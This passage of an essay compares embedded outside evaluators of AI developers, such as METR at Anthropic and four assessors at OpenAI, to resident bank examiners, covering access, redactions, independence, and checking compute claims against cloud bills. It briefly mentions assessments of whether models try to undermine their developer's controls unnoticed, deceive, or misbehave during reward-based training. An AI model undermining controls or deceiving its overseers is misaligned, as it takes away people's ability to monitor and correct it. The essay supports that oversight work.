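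In August 2012, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international standard that covers workplace safety. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors might have found the danger by trying the exits on an ordinary working day, which is a good reason for examiners to test an operator's controls instead of reading about them.

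These cases don't show how often good marks mislead, and the disasters that good controls prevent are hard to count. But an operator's risk also depends on its customers. A careful operator with thousands of customers running AI agents could easily host more dangerous work than a careless one whose only customer forecasts the weather.

### Examining the developer

An AI developer knows its own code, training data and test results, so an examiner there can ask about the work directly. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, before release. Many also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Outside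 testers, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, have found gaps in developers' internal monitoring.

METR has adopted part of the format of bank supervision. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, whether or not a company had just released a product.

An outsider who can read internal documents may also discover how little evidence supports a conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR found that an important judgment about risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A bank examiner can similarly find that the file for a highly rated loan contains only a short memo.

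### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and cited bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information, including details of its computing and training, could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive.

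EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

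METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this worked in practice when METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR.

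METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

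Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone who saw only the public version couldn't have known how close the company's estimate was to two.

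### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in response to Amodei's pledge. In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said that, depending on the assessment, they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of partly trained models.

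Two of the assessors set out their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others. The four have different jobs:

| Assessor | Main subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
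| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run so far that uses rewards to shape behavior | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and may request redactions of nonpublic information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, although the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce isn't accepting payment.

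Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. A bank examiner, by contrast, can question a bank's officers under oath and doesn't need the bank's permission to use the answers.

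Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

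### How much are they like bank examiners?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Bank examiners differ on this last point, since a bank can't dismiss them for writing a critical report.

The point about authority is right, and it applies equally to OpenAI's assessors. Independence is harder to judge. METR disclosed the redactions and criticized the survey of 16 employees, which is some evidence that it will publish things Anthropic might prefer to leave out. But neither threatened to stop an important product, so we don't know how METR or Anthropic would behave if a finding did.

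Banks generally can't publish their examination reports, so even with the redactions, the public learns more about Anthropic from METR than it usually learns about a bank from its examiner. But the officials who read a bank's full report can order the bank to change its behavior, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

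Deep access also makes evaluators attractive to thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

### Which company should the examiner visit?

The answer depends on who is doing the computing. If a developer has its own cluster, one visit can cover both the chips and the work they run. The examiner can read the code, question the researchers and compare their answers with what the chips are doing. But the developer would supply nearly all of this evidence, so the examiner would also need records from chip makers, utilities and banks.

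If the developer rents its chips from a cloud company, the examiner should visit the developer first to find out what it is training and how it tests the model. The cloud company can't answer those questions, but it has a separate record of how much computing the developer bought and when. It may also know about something the developer didn't mention, such as a second cluster rented through a subsidiary.

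Small, unknown customers are the hardest case. An operator may have thousands of them, and an examiner has no reason to visit a particular one until someone becomes suspicious. Many run open-weight models, so examining the model's developer wouldn't show how they use it. For these customers, examiners would have to depend mostly on the operator's controls, even though good controls are only weak evidence that a particular customer is harmless.

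### Checking a developer's account against the cloud bill

Evaluators who work inside a developer still get most of their evidence from it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its nonpublic evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny, the 2026 assessment of research speed also used Anthropic's internal data on training compute. An operator's bill could provide an outside check on such data.

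Suppose the start-up that rented 20,000 chips for 90 days tells an examiner that it used 30 million chip-hours to train its main model, 8 million for experiments and 3 million to serve users. That adds up to 41 million, but the cloud company billed it for 43.2 million. If the chips ran at 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second during the missing 2.2 million hours, they would have performed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European Union's threshold. Idle chips may well explain the gap, but the examiner can now ask the start-up to account for those hours.

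The examiner could also check the start-up's dates against the cloud company's records. If the start-up says it paused a training run on June 1 after a worrying test, the cloud company's power readings and network traffic should change on that date. If the chips stayed just as busy, the start-up would have to show what else they were doing. The cloud company's records couldn't confirm that the test took place or that the start-up reported its result honestly, so the examiner would still need access to the start-up.

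The bill also covers only one cloud company. To find the others, the examiner could go through the start-up's payments and ask each operator to confirm what it supplied. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR can ask a developer for these bills, but it can't compel a cloud company to confirm them. A public examiner would need legal power over both companies to make the comparison without their consent.
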